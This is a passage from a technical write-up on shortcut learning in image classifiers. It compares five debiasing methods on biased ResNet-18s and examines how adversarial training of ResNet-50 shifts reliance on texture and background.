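### What changes under equal conditions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. Delzer and Bender trained one biased ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied all five methods to it. They did not include adversarial training, but their study shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the conditions.

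Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of label and spurious feature had only eight training images and two validation images. Group DRO appeared earlier, as did retraining the last layer on balanced images, here called deep feature reweighting (DFR). P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's features that encodes the shortcut, and RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction. CFKD adds counterfactual images that a teacher has labelled. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature.

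| Dataset and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Same, cue rare in one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
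| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

DFR and group DRO had done well in earlier studies with hundreds of images in the rare groups, but here DFR barely helped on the drawn squares. The ranking of the methods also changed between the two versions of the tissue dataset, with RR-ClArC going from first to last. Each dataset had only one starting network, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

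Choosing the settings was the hardest part. When a rare group has only two validation images, getting one more right or wrong changes the average accuracy across the four groups by 12.5 points. On the follicles, the P-ClArC version with the best validation score reached 76.6% on the test images, while a version that differed only in how it computed the shortcut's direction reached 81.1%. Tuning adversarial training by its accuracy on a handful of exceptions to the shortcut, such as gulls in forests, will be difficult for the same reason.

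Delzer and Bender's comparison was not neutral, even though every method used the same data. DFR works best with images the network was not trained on, but they gave it part of the training set. The networks usually classified nearly all of those images correctly already, so DFR had little error to learn from. The same problem could spoil the last-layer check described earlier, which should therefore use new images. CFKD used a teacher network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. The other four methods had a different kind of outside help, correct labels for the spurious feature.

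Their small samples also contained unplanned shortcuts. Some tissue images had a black bar, and by chance all of these were in the healthy class. In a dataset of blond and dark-haired people, background colour seemed to correlate with hair colour. A list of shortcuts should therefore come from the actual training sample, even when the experimenter designed the dataset.

### Reading two ResNet-50 results together

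Two published results together look like substitution, since adversarial training seems to have made texture less important and backgrounds more important. Gavrikov and colleagues found that ℓ2 training with a budget of 3 raised a ResNet-50's share of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 17.4% to 44.0%. Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 training with a budget of 5 raised the relative loss caused by swapped backgrounds from 9.7% to 18.9%. Both studies used networks from the same public release, so they share the same standard network.

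The two results come from networks adversarially trained with different budgets, which have 62.8% and 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet. This is probably the smaller problem. Shape answers rose steadily with the budget and background gaps grew almost steadily, so both networks probably show both changes.

The metrics are a bigger obstacle, because the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images does not measure how much accuracy a network loses without texture. The nearest result on the scale of R comes from Chen and colleagues' matched pictures. On those, ℓ2 training with a budget of 3 reduced a ResNet-50's loss from random styles only from 0.89 to 0.84. Reliance on texture may therefore fall much less than the cue-conflict scores suggest.

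Lower accuracy could also explain part of the background result. *Noise or Signal* gives accuracies in percent for five ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, from which R follows:

| Same-class background | Random background | R |
|---|---|---|
| 69.7 | 56.1 | 0.20 |
| 79.7 | 67.8 | 0.15 |
| 81.7 | 73.0 | 0.11 |
| 82.3 | 76.3 | 0.07 |
| 85.4 | 77.6 | 0.09 |

The least accurate of these networks has an R of 0.20 without adversarial training, slightly more than the 0.189 of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. If that ResNet-50 scored about 70% with same-class backgrounds, its reliance on backgrounds was normal for its accuracy. If it scored 80%, its reliance was higher than that of any ordinary network in the table with similar accuracy. Five networks with different architectures make a rough baseline, but they show that a doubling of R is not conclusive by itself. The earlier comparison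 between norms is better evidence that accuracy is not the whole explanation.

The networks are public, so anyone could run both tests on all the released ResNet-50s without new adversarial training, add a texture test scored by R, and compare the results with those of a dozen weaker standard networks.
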